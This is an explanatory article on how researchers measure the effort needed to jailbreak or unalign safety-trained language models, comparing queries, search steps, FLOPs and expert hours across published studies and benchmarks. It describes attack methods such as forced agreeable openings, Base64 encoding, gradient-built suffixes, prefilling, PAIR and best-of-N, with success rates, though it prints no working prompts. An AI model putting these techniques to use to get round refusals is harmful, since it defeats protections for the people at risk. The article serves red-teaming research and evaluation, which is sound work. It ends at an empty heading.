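# How many optimisation steps or crafted inputs it takes to jailbreak an aligned language model

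## How models learn to refuse, and what a jailbreak is

A large language model is a program that generates text. Companies that build chatbots on these models train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with weapons or fraud. Researchers call a model with this training "aligned", though the word can also refer to the much larger problem of getting AI systems to act on human values. Soon after ChatGPT's release in 2022, users were sharing ways around its refusals on social media. Some people reword the request. Others run a program that searches for a string of characters that gets the model to answer, or they alter the model itself. Researchers try to measure how much work each method takes, in search steps, prompts, repeated attempts or training examples.

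### How refusal gets into a model

A language model handles text in pieces called tokens. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) defines a token as a word, part of a word, or punctuation. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its probability is 0.36.

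Whether a model refuses can vary between attempts at the same request. Suppose a model opens its reply to a dangerous request with an apology 98% of the time and with a word of agreement the other 2%. Someone who sends the request often enough will probably get a reply that opens with agreement.

Training sets these probabilities. A model contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and training changes them to lower a quantity called the loss. For text prediction, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. It is about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01 and about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving how fast the loss rises or falls as that weight changes. Each optimisation step in training computes the gradient on a batch of examples and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction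 that lowers the loss.

Most of the computation in training a language model goes into pre-training, in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers then fine-tune the base model by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on requests paired with the answers they want, including refusals of harmful requests. In preference or reward training, the model's own answers get scores, often from human raters, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One common variant, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model directly on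 pairs of a better and a worse answer.

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured how each training stage affects refusal. They attacked four successive versions of Tulu 3, a model with 8 billion weights, using 200 harmful requests. They wrapped each request in disguises drawn at random from eight stock ones, allowed ten tries, and used another language model to judge whether the answers were harmful. The base model complied with every request. The share fell to 50% after supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 67% after DPO and 90% after a final stage of reward training on tasks with checkable answers. In this model, supervised fine-tuning produced the drop in compliance and later training reversed much of it. The study covers only one model family, and other training pipelines may behave differently.

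None of these stages aims to delete knowledge. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, point to the training objective of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. The objective penalises the model for drifting from the base model's probabilities and rewards it for continuing to predict pre-training text well. The developers wanted to keep the model's abilities, and in doing so they also kept some that they would rather it did not use.

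In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied GPT2-medium after DPO had taught it to avoid toxic language. The capabilities from pre-training were "not removed, but rather bypassed", and a simple intervention brought the toxic output back. GPT2-medium is tiny by present standards, and avoiding toxic language is different from refusing requests, so the result is suggestive evidence about chatbots rather than proof. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes a similar view of safety fine-tuning in general, as a suppressive "wrapper" over abilities that remain. The review contrasts this with filtering dangerous material out of the pre-training data. It cites models of 6.9 billion weights, trained on filtered data, that still resisted malicious fine-tuning after 10,000 optimisation steps on text about biological threats.

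### Jailbreaks and unalignment

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, without changing the model's weights. Unalignment instead removes the refusals by changing the model itself, either by training it further or by editing its weights or its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text).

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something it was trained to refuse, without changing the model. For example, a bookshop's chatbot might be trained never to give away the ending of a detective novel. It refuses when a customer asks who the murderer is, but complies when the customer asks for a letter of apology from the murderer to the victim's family, signed with a full name. The chatbot still refuses the next customer who asks the plain question. Unalignment removes the refusal through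 further training. If an employee trained a copy of the model for a few more steps on conversations that give endings away, the copy would reveal endings to everyone, probably including those of novels that weren't in the employee's examples.

Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *GRP-Obliteration*. Jailbreaks change only the input and typically need fresh effort for each unsafe behaviour, because the model's safety mechanisms remain intact. An unaligned model answers unsafe requests without a specially crafted input. The distinction also affects how prompts are counted. The "single prompt" used to unalign a model in this paper is training material that the model answers repeatedly while its weights change, whereas a single jailbreak prompt is one message to a model that stays the same.

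A model can stop refusing harmful requests and still be able to tell them from harmless ones. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports on three code-writing models that harmful fine-tuning had made overwhelmingly compliant. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity could still pick out the harmful requests. In the later layers, their AUC stayed above 0.97, meaning that a randomly chosen harmful request outscored a randomly chosen harmless one more than 97% of the time. The researchers trained a new classifier for each version of each model, so the result shows that the information was still readable, though the original safety mechanism may have changed.

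### Access, queries and judges

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, while one with black-box access can only send messages and read the replies. Open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, give everyone white-box access because their developers publish the weights for download. Closed models run on the developer's servers, and users reach them through a website or an API (an interface for other programs).

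Many attacks rely on access somewhere between the full weights and a chat window. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, sort their target models by whether the attacker gets the full weights, the log-probabilities of the output tokens, or just the tokens. Log-probabilities let the attacker see whether a change to the prompt has made the model more likely to agree, even while it is still refusing. Some APIs have also allowed prefilling, in which the user writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues. Others let customers fine-tune a closed model, so an attacker can remove its alignment without seeing the weights. Wei and colleagues, by contrast, assumed an attacker with only a chat window, who could not alter earlier messages or the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions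 to the model). The term "black-box" can therefore refer to quite different levels of access in different papers.

Each request sent to the target model is a query. A judge, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another language model, decides whether the reply counts as a success. Andriushchenko and colleagues define the attacker's task as finding, for a harmful request R, a prompt P such that JUDGE(LLM(P), R) = YES. Their judge was GPT-4, and they accepted only a score of ten out of ten. Wei and colleagues labelled replies by hand and counted any on-topic answer as a success, whatever its quality, so a vague, useless paragraph could pass their test but fail the GPT-4 one.

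The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests for which an attack produces an answer judged harmful. ASR@N is the share for which at least one of N attempts succeeds.

### The question, stated exactly

Measuring how little effort a jailbreak takes requires definitions of success and effort. Most of the notation here comes from Ehghaghi and colleagues. Let R(M, a, n) be the share of a stated set of requests on which attack *a* succeeds against model M within *n* queries, according to a stated judge. For a target rate τ, say 50%, the effort required is the smallest *n* for which R(M, a, n) ≥ τ. The attacker's access limits which attacks are possible, and effort can also be measured in units other than queries.

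The idea resembles the "work factor" of classical computer security, which is the computational effort needed to break a system. Ehghaghi and colleagues give an example of two models that a success rate alone can't distinguish, one that complies on the first attempt and one that complies only on the tenth. If the attacker is allowed ten queries, the attack success rate is 100% for both.

An invented example shows how much the answer depends on the terms. A tester with black-box access sends ten requests to a chatbot, rewording each one until the judge accepts an answer or the tester has used 100 queries. Nine requests first succeed at queries 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 6, 9, 14 and 40, and the tenth never succeeds. Half have succeeded by the third query, so a limit of three queries per request is enough for an ASR of 50%. In the table, the tester changes one thing at a time.

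| What changes | First successes, in queries | Target ASR | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 6, 9, 14, 40, never | 50% | 3 |
| The target rate | the same | 90% | 40 |
| The requests: two very hard ones replace the two easiest | 2, 3, 3, 6, 9, 14, 40, never (three) | 50% | 9 |
| The judge: only correct, usable answers count | 2, 3, 4, 5, 12, 20, 30, 60, never (two) | 50% | 12 |
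| The model: a later version | 8, 15, 22, 51, 70, never (five) | 50% | 70 |
| The access: the tester may prefill the answer | 1 (seven requests), 4, 11, never | 50% | 1 |

A headline could accurately report any of these numbers. A tester who has the model's weights might count weight updates instead of queries. Each number is only an upper limit on the effort needed, because it comes from the particular attack the tester used, and someone may find another that takes less effort.

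### Where the question comes from

The history of jailbreaks begins with image classifiers. By 2014 researchers had shown that a tiny change to a picture, often invisible to a person, could make a classifier give a completely different label. Training adjusts the model's weights, but an attacker holds them fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and adjusts the pixels so that the classifier errs. One early technique, the fast gradient sign method, needs only one such step. Text is harder to attack this way because tokens are discrete, so a word can't be changed slightly. Wei and colleagues note that jailbreaks also have a different aim, which is to elicit something the model can do rather than to cause a mistake.

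Their July 2023 paper was an early attempt to explain why safety training fails, and it proposed two failure modes. The first is competing objectives. A model is trained to predict text, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can set the first two objectives against the third. For example, a prompt can include an instruction to begin the answer with an innocent, agreeable phrase. Training to follow instructions favours writing that phrase, and a refusal would be very unusual text after it. With one query for each of 32 harmful requests, this worked on GPT-4 for 22% of them. When the required opening was only a greeting, it worked for 6%.

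The second is mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand inputs that it never learned to refuse. Writing the 32 requests in Base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits, succeeded on GPT-4 for 34% of them. It succeeded on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo for only 3%, mostly because that model could not read Base64. GPT-4's greater ability made it more vulnerable to this attack. Wei and colleagues argued that larger models and more data would not by themselves fix either kind of failure.

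Combining tricks worked much better than using one alone. At least one of the three strongest attacks succeeded on 96% of 317 further requests against GPT-4, and on 99% against Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Claude v1.3 had resisted every role-play attack but was vulnerable to others, which suggests that its developers had trained it against role-play in particular.

The success rates are out of date because they describe models from early 2023. The explanation is still used, though it was never fully settled. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the closed models and called their confirmation indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the two failure modes as a prominent hypothesis about a problem that was insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) returns to the second failure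 mode, using attacks that combine techniques a model can resist individually.

Wei and colleagues wrote most of their prompts by hand. Later the same month, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which introduced the first automatic search that reliably found jailbreaks for such models. The search uses gradients to build a suffix, a string of tokens appended to the request, that makes the model likely to agree. The team developed suffixes on small open-weight models, then tried them on commercial models whose internals it could not access. In these 2023 tests, the suffixes worked on up to 84% of requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on 2.1% of those to Claude. Because the program improves a suffix in rounds, it can also record how many rounds a jailbreak took, which is one measure of effort.

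## Units of attack effort, from steps and queries to computation

A count of rounds suits an automatic search like that of Zou and colleagues, but not a manually written prompt or an attack that retrains the model. Research on jailbreaks and unalignment uses eight main units of effort, and each leaves something out.

| Unit | What one unit is | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Search step | One round in which a program improves an attack input | How many candidate inputs the program tries in that round |
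| Weight update | One adjustment of the model's weights during further training | How much text goes into the adjustment |
| Query | One request to the target model | The length of the text, and any work between queries |
| Crafted prompt | One finished attack text | The drafts that failed |
| Training example | One item of training data | How often the training repeats it |
| FLOP | One arithmetic operation, such as an addition, on numbers with a fractional part | Human skill, waiting time and the risk of detection |
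| Expert hour | One hour of a skilled person's work | How skilled the person is, and what tools and earlier attacks they start with |
| Dollar | One dollar of fees, hardware or wages | Whatever the estimate does not price, which is often the wages |

These units have no fixed conversion rate, so an attack that needs few queries may still need a lot of computation. *Jailbreaking the Matrix* (2026) describes an attack that interferes with a model's internal activity while the model runs. The attack averages two queries per success, but that count omits the extra passes through the model needed to work out where to interfere. The paper therefore also reports internal passes, FLOPs per success and waiting time. When it compares the attack with simpler ones, it allows each simpler attack as many tries as the same amount of computation permits.

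Queries also differ in length. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which turns published attacks into runnable code, measured the average number of tokens per query. In one attack, PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting the request in response to the target's replies. PAIR used many tokens and had a high success rate, but several attacks with competitive rates used far fewer.

The ordinary attack success rate ignores how much effort a success took within the tester's budget. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) therefore proposes a cost-aware rate, in which a failure scores zero and a success loses points according to the square of the number of steps. An adjustable constant sets the size of the penalty, and setting it to zero gives the ordinary rate. A single number is easy to rank, but two teams with identical data can get different scores if they choose different constants. Plotting the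 success rate at every budget avoids having to choose a constant.

### Finding an attack and using it again

Some attacks start afresh for every request. Others take a lot of work to find and almost none to reuse. Suppose that finding an attack costs *F*, each use costs *u*, and the attacker uses it on *n* requests and succeeds on a share *p* of them. The average cost per success is then

(*F*/*n* + *u*) / *p*.

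In an invented example, if an attack costs $1,000 to find and two cents per use, and succeeds 75% of the time, an attacker with one request pays over $1,300 per success. That falls to $1.36 with a thousand requests and four cents with 100,000.

Very low published prices tend to be values of *u*. *The Trojan Example* (2025) estimates that five rounds of its attack cost $0.0185 per request in API fees, with GPT-4o as the target and a cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, preparing the prompts. Even a single round succeeded on more than 70% of requests for most targets, and the paper concludes that the attack works because of the structure of its template, not extensive searching. The estimate leaves out the labour of the researchers who designed that template, the most important part of the attack.

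FLOP counts also leave out human effort. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, measured the total FLOPs needed to create each attack. By that measure, a jailbreak copied from an internet forum requires no computation, however long its author spent on it.

The distinction matters most for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the test requests in at least one of five domains, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Its estimate of the dollars needed to find one such jailbreak is a value of *F*. A per-request figure from another paper may be much smaller and still add up to more over a few hundred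 requests. If a company patches a jailbreak early, the attacker has fewer uses over which to spread the cost of finding it. Timm and colleagues expected companies to have patched widely shared prompts, so they adapted public prompts instead of copying them.

*TRACE* (2026) divides the average effort per request, including failed attempts, by the success rate to get the expected effort per successful jailbreak. It then divides the result with a defence in place by the result without one, so a ratio of five means that each success takes five times as much effort with the defence.

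The invented tester in the previous section shows how much failures can raise the average number of queries per success. That tester needed three queries per request to reach a 50% success rate. The nine successes took 79 queries and the one failure took 100, or about 20 queries per success. Had the tester given up on each request after 14 queries, there would have been eight successes, at about eight queries per success. The number of queries per success therefore depends partly on when the attacker gives up.

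### The cost in computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a fixed query budget treats all attacks as equally costly, when their computation can differ by orders of magnitude. They propose adding up the FLOPs of everything the attack runs, including the target model, the judge, any attacking model and any gradient calculations. They call the running total computational pressure and state it in TFLOPs, or trillions of operations. (Chip makers use a similar abbreviation for trillions of operations per second, which is a speed.)

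For each budget from one to ten attempts per request, the researchers record the average cumulative computation and the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded. Plotting one against the other gives a risk-compute curve. They summarise the curve with two numbers:

- **Compute to 50% risk** is the computation at which the attack has succeeded on half of the requests. If the curve never gets that high within the budget, the value is infinite.
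- **Average efficiency** is the success rate gained per TFLOP, averaged over the curve. A higher value means that the model is easier to exploit.

The second number, average efficiency, is useful when the first is infinite. Neither PAIR nor the gradient attack reached a 50% success rate against one version of Tulu 3, so the first number was infinite for both, but PAIR's average efficiency was seven times the gradient attack's.

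The cost of a single step follows from a standard approximation. When a model with *N* weights reads or writes one token, it does about one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2*N* FLOPs. Working backwards through the model to get a gradient takes about twice as much again, so a token costs about 6*N* in total. Let *T*, *J* and *A* be the numbers of tokens that the target, the judge and the attacking model process in a step, and let *N* with the matching subscript be the size of each model. In simplified form, the three kinds of attack cost:

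- **Template attack**, which puts the request into a ready-made disguise: 2*N*ₜ*T* + 2*N*ⱼ*J*
- **Model-refined attack**, in which another model rewrites the prompt: 2*N*ₜ*T* + 2*N*ⱼ*J* + 2*N*ₐ*A*
- **Gradient attack**, which computes a gradient over a prompt of *S* tokens and then tries *k* altered versions of it: 2*N*ₜ*T* + 2*N*ⱼ*J* + 6*N*ₜ*S* + 2*N*ₜ*kS*

This example uses a target and a judge with 8 billion weights each, the sizes in the Tulu 3 experiments, and invented text lengths. If the target processes 250 tokens and the judge 350, a template step takes 9.6 TFLOPs. If an attacking model with 7 billion weights also processes 400 tokens, that adds 5.6 TFLOPs, so a model-refined step takes 15.2. For a gradient step with a 100-token prompt and 32 altered versions, computing the gradient adds 4.8 TFLOPs to the template step's 9.6, and testing the versions adds 51.2. The total is 65.6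 TFLOPs, or 6.8 times the template step.

Testing candidates accounts for most of the computation in the gradient step. With 500 candidates instead of 32, the step would take about 85 times as much computation as a template step, but it would still be one step in a paper that counted search steps. The judge accounts for more than half of the computation in the template step. An attacker who read the replies personally would lower the FLOP count, but that count would not include the time spent reading.

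On the Tulu 3 base model, reaching 50% took 59.3 TFLOPs with the gradient attack and 9.2 with templates. The ratio of 6.4 is close to the one in the example. The base model hardly refuses, so these figures should be near the compute needed for a single step.

The gap is wider on the final, safety-trained version of Tulu 3.

| Attack on the final Tulu 3 model (8 billion weights) | TFLOPs to reach 50% of requests | Multiple of the template attack |
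|---|---|---|
| Gradient search for a suffix | 503.6 | 19.6 |
| Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | 72.4 | 2.8 |
| Stock templates | 25.7 | 1 |

The twentyfold gap reflects differences in both the compute per step and the number of steps. Between the base model and the final one, the template attack's compute rose by a factor of 2.8 and the gradient attack's by 8.5. If the base-model figures are roughly the compute for one step, the gradient attack needed about three times as many steps, each using about six times as much compute. Counting queries would have shown only the threefold difference. In a repeat test on a second set of 100 requests, which partly overlaps with the first, the gap was eighteenfold.

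Ten steps is a very short run for a gradient search, so the comparison doesn't show what longer searches can do. The 25.7 TFLOPs also exclude the work of inventing the templates, which came ready-made. Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that FLOPs are a theoretical measure that may not reflect memory limits, delays, or how well the work can run in parallel. The study also measures FLOPs across model sizes, stages of training, categories of harm and attacks transferred between models, and the computation required varies with all of them.

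All three amounts of computation are very small. A current data-centre chip can do about a thousand trillion operations per second at its peak, so even the gradient attack's 503.6 TFLOPs would take about half a second at that speed, and perhaps several seconds in practice. For a model of this size, the amount of computation is useful for comparing the attacks, but it would hardly stop anyone from using them.

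The approximation also allows a rough comparison with unalignment. One weight update on a single 500-token example takes about 24 TFLOPs for an 8-billion-weight model, close to what the template attack uses per request to reach 50%. A hundred such updates take 2,400 TFLOPs, about as much as the template attack uses on 93 requests. If those updates removed the model's refusals, every later request would need only an ordinary query. The estimate covers only the updates, so a method like that of Russinovich and colleagues, in which the model answers the training prompt many times and a judge scores the answers, needs more computation.

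### How far the analogy with cryptography goes

Ehghaghi and colleagues draw on the work factor in cryptography, which is the amount of work needed to break a system. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3 × 10³⁸, and each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. Cryptographers assume that the attacker knows the system's design, so its security has to come from that work rather than from keeping the design secret. By analogy, one might ask whether an attacker could do the work a jailbreak requires, as well as whether the jailbreak is possible.

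A work factor for jailbreaks is weaker than one for encryption in two respects. Designers of a cipher can set the computation needed to try every key by choosing the key's length, but nobody knows how to set in advance the computation needed for a jailbreak. The 25.7 TFLOPs for Tulu 3 is only the lowest figure among three attacks. Also, finding one person's key normally doesn't help an attacker find the next person's, while a universal jailbreak works for everyone who copies it. A work factor for jailbreaks would therefore need two values, one for the first attacker and a much lower one for the rest.

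### Other studies that count FLOPs

Three months before Ehghaghi and colleagues published their framework, Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, also compared attacks by FLOPs. They tested four kinds: optimisation, rewriting by a model, repeated sampling with selection of the best result, and genetic search, which mutates and recombines prompts. To the results they fitted a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. In its simplest form, the success score after computation *C* is

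*S*(*C*) = *S*ₘₐₓ(1 − e^(−*C*/*k*)),

where *S*ₘₐₓ is the ceiling and *k* sets the speed of the rise. An attack gets 63% of the way to its ceiling after spending *k*, and 95% after spending three times as much. The ceiling explains how compute to 50% risk can be infinite. If an attack levels off at 40%, no further spending on it will reach half of the requests. An infinite value in a ten-step test can also mean that the curve was still rising when the test ended, so the two cases need separating.

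Wang and colleagues found that attacks that rewrite the prompt in ordinary language tend to achieve more per FLOP than optimisation-based ones. When both kinds started from the same state, the rewriting attacks also made more progress in their next step, so their advantage doesn't come only from using less computation per step. The review *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge", 2026) likewise describes white-box attacks as needing a lot of computation and template attacks as needing little. For classification tasks, in which a model sorts text into categories, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* found that more attack computation smoothly raised the success rate, even against models trained to resist attacks.

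The earlier study by Boreiko and colleagues seems to support the opposite conclusion. They tested five attacks on ten open-weight models and concluded that searches over individual tokens clearly beat attacks in which a language model writes the prompt. The best search succeeded on 89% of requests on average, and on 82% when its prompts had to pass a filter that rejects unusual word combinations. PAIR succeeded on 13% in both cases.

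The winning search, from Andriushchenko and colleagues, changes tokens at random, keeps the changes that help, and needs no gradients. It also puts the request in a hand-written template, so it belongs partly to the family of attacks that the other two studies found to need little computation. The gradient attack in the same test averaged only 28% without the filter and 24% with it. The studies also used different models and different versions of the attacks, and Boreiko and colleagues gave every target a system prompt telling it to behave safely. Their result is a good reason not to assume that all optimisation attacks need similar amounts of computation, but it gives little support to the idea that gradient attacks need less.

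### Human skill and the risk of a ban

FLOPs measure computation, but an attack's success can depend more on the attacker's expertise. Timm and colleagues tested this almost directly. They assembled 1,000 jailbreak candidates at random from a collection of 67 known techniques, and one experienced tester put together another 500 by choosing combinations that tend to work. Against xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 random candidates were universal jailbreaks, compared with 385 of the expert's 500. Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the random candidates and 231 of the expert's were universal jailbreaks.

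On Grok, 6% of the random candidates and 77% of the expert's worked as universal jailbreaks; on Gemini, 2% and 46% did. Sending a candidate takes roughly the same computation whoever chose it, so a FLOP count would show almost none of this difference. However, neither set contained a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the expert did best where random choice already worked. On this evidence, expertise greatly reduces the effort needed to exploit an existing weakness, but it may not create one where the defences are strong.

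*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) examined more than 500 attacker-target pairs and found that more capable models make better attackers. But two attacking models of the same size use about the same number of FLOPs per token, even if one is much better at persuasion.

The other objection is that computation doesn't measure an attacker's exposure. He, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fair ASR* that companies limit how often customers can use their models, and that repeated harmful requests can bring warnings or a suspended account. An attacker can run calculations at home without revealing anything, but may lose access partway through if the same amount of computation goes into queries to a commercial model. Outsiders also generally don't know how many FLOPs a closed model uses. He and colleagues therefore count calls to the target, including those that end in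 a refusal or a block, and record calls to the attacking model separately.

With that method, the ranking of attacks depends on the budget. TAP explores a branching tree of rewritten prompts, while best-of-N keeps sending randomly altered versions of the request. Against Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, TAP had succeeded on 60.5% of 200 requests after five calls per request, and best-of-N on 43.5%. After 100 calls, best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%.

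An attack can also make few calls to the target because it does more of its work elsewhere. One attack in the study, ReNeLLM, averaged only 3.9 target calls, but it could generate several rewrites with its attacking model before each call. No attack that used an attacking model was efficient in both target calls and attacking-model calls.

For an open-weight model, FLOPs are the more natural unit, since the attacker runs a private copy and has no account to lose. For a closed model, target calls are easier to observe and closer to what the provider can restrict. If a provider closes an account after ten suspicious requests, an attack that needs 40 fails on that account, however little computation it uses, and the attacker has to find another. But counting target calls leaves out the number of tokens, the provider's fees and, as He and colleagues acknowledge, the labour of writing templates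 by hand.

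## How the experiments are set up and what counts as success

In most experiments that count steps or queries, researchers choose a list of harmful requests, fix the attacker's access and budget, run the attack on each request, judge the replies, and report the share of requests on which it succeeded.

Ehghaghi and colleagues stopped working on each request as soon as their judge recorded a success, or after ten rounds if it never did. They ran the whole procedure with ten random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in a run) and averaged the results.

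### The requests

The experiments repeatedly use five public sets of requests. Zou and colleagues released the oldest, AdvBench, with their suffix search in 2023. The table describes four of the five, and its figure for HarmBench refers to the set that Ehghaghi and colleagues used.

| Benchmark | Harmful requests | Usual rule for success |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520, written by a language model | The reply contains no phrase from a list of refusals |
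| HarmBench | 200 in six categories | A classifier trained for the purpose finds the harmful behaviour in the reply |
| JailbreakBench | 100, ten in each of ten categories, such as malware | A general language model gives a yes-or-no verdict |
| StrongREJECT | 313 in six categories, such as violence and disinformation | A language model scores the reply from 0 to 1 for usefulness |

The fifth, SORRY-Bench, has its own list of harm categories. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that SORRY-Bench's developers restrict access to the prompts and number the versions. Restricting access helps because a company can train its model on published prompts and raise its score without making the model more robust. Maple and colleagues keep their own attack prompts private for the same reason. Their benchmark, from an industry consortium, starts from 264 requests,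 24 for each of eleven hazards.

Researchers still use the older sets. In October 2026, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues tested attacks on 50 AdvBench requests, a subset without near-duplicates (*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*). Ehghaghi and colleagues used HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) applies JailbreakBench's 100 requests to recent Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 models. Nguyen and colleagues used StrongREJECT's scoring instructions but not its requests, so readers can't tell from a benchmark's name which judge the researchers used.

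The sets also overlap. *JailbreakBench* (2024) takes 18% of its requests from AdvBench and another 27% from HarmBench and a related dataset, so good results on two benchmarks are not entirely independent evidence.

Some requests are poor tests because they repeat others. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, counted 24 AdvBench prompts that ask for bomb-making instructions, so an attack that works on that topic is counted as succeeding 24 times. Other requests aren't clearly harmful. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, compared 17 attacks on 160 questions, each checked by two people. For 31% of the questions, Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, gave answers that counted as successes even without an attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that some of the questions are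 innocuous, such as one about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten questions about political activities, they considered only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. Innocuous questions need no jailbreak, so including them makes the model look easier to attack.

Success rates are also less precise when measured on fewer requests. By the formula Souly and colleagues use, a rate measured on 313 requests can be off by about five percentage points in either direction, at 90% confidence. With 50 requests the margin is about twelve points, enough to reverse many published rankings.

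### Keyword matching and model judges

The simplest judge searches each reply for a list of refusal phrases and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. Nguyen and colleagues compared this rule with a language model that followed StrongREJECT's scoring instructions, using eight attacks on three small open-weight models. One attack translates the request into a language that is rare in training data, then translates the reply back. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases by keyword matching, the most of any attack, but in only four according to the model judge, the fewest of any attack. When the researchers read 50 of the replies, they found that 31 were just the request translated back into English.

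Model judges also disagree with one another, and which one is stricter depends on the attack. In the same study, a persuasion attack succeeded in 53% of cases according to the StrongREJECT-style judge but 7% according to a classifier trained on human preferences. For the translation attack, the StrongREJECT-style judge gave a success rate of 3% and the classifier gave 63%.

Human labels give some idea of which judges to trust. Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 replies and rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. Keyword matching overstated the average score by 0.48, while the HarmBench classifier and the StrongREJECT judge each overstated it by about 0.01. Keyword matching's ranking of jailbreaks also correlated negatively with the human ranking.

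Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six automated judges on two sets of human-labelled replies. On the harder set, which contained no outright refusals, the JailbreakBench judge agreed with the human labels 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the replies it counted as successful jailbreaks really were. The StrongREJECT judge agreed 93.0% of the time. JADES, a newer judge that breaks each request into smaller questions, did best on both sets, though its developers had built one of the sets. Mu ran five of the judges on the same underlying model, so the results mostly compare judging methods, and the judges' original versions may perform differently.

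Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of such errors. Let α be the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly passes. The expected ASR is then

*t*α + *f*(1 − α).

Suppose two models both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. If *t* is 0.90 and *f* is 0.30 for the first model, its measured ASR is 60%. If *t* is 0.76 and *f* is 0.16 for the second, its measured ASR is 46%. The second model looks safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on its replies.

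A judge's error rates can also change from one set of replies to another. On a human-labelled sample, the judge that Maple and colleagues chose missed 16.4% of hazardous replies and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. If those rates had held throughout the benchmark, about 37.9% or more of replies would have been counted as unsafe, even for models that gave only safe ones. The benchmark recorded 11.1% without attacks and 18.7% with them, so the judge must have flagged a much smaller share of safe replies in the full test, perhaps because more of them were plain refusals.

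Repeated attempts make false positives more damaging. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 5% of harmless replies as successful jailbreaks, independently each time. If an attacker makes 50 attempts per request on a model that never complies, the judge will record at least one success for about 92% of requests.

### A reply that isn't a refusal may still be useless

StrongREJECT scores a refusal as zero. For other replies, the judge rates how specific and how convincing the text is, each from 1 to 5, and the score is

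(specific + convincing − 2) / 8.

A reply rated 4 for being specific and 3 for being convincing scores 0.625, which passes the 0.5 threshold that Nguyen and colleagues used. A vague reply rated 2 for being specific, and still 3 for being convincing, would not pass.

Counting only replies with useful detail can remove most of an attack's successes. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an attacker had 100 attempts at each of 100 requests against a defended version of Llama 3.1. The judge found a harmful reply for 67 requests, but a reply with specifics of practical use for only 24. On Gemma 2, a Google model, the numbers were 15 and 1.

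One reason for the gap is that jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse. Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks on harmful requests sent to Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training, and on harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. Dolphin would answer the harmful requests without a jailbreak, so any fall in its scores reflected poorer answers. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals tended to reduce answer quality most. Exceptions included PAIR and persuasion, which remained among the most effective attacks when the researchers scored usefulness. An attack that needs one query to avoid a refusal may therefore need many more to get a good answer, if it ever gets one.

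### Attempts, stopping rules and selection

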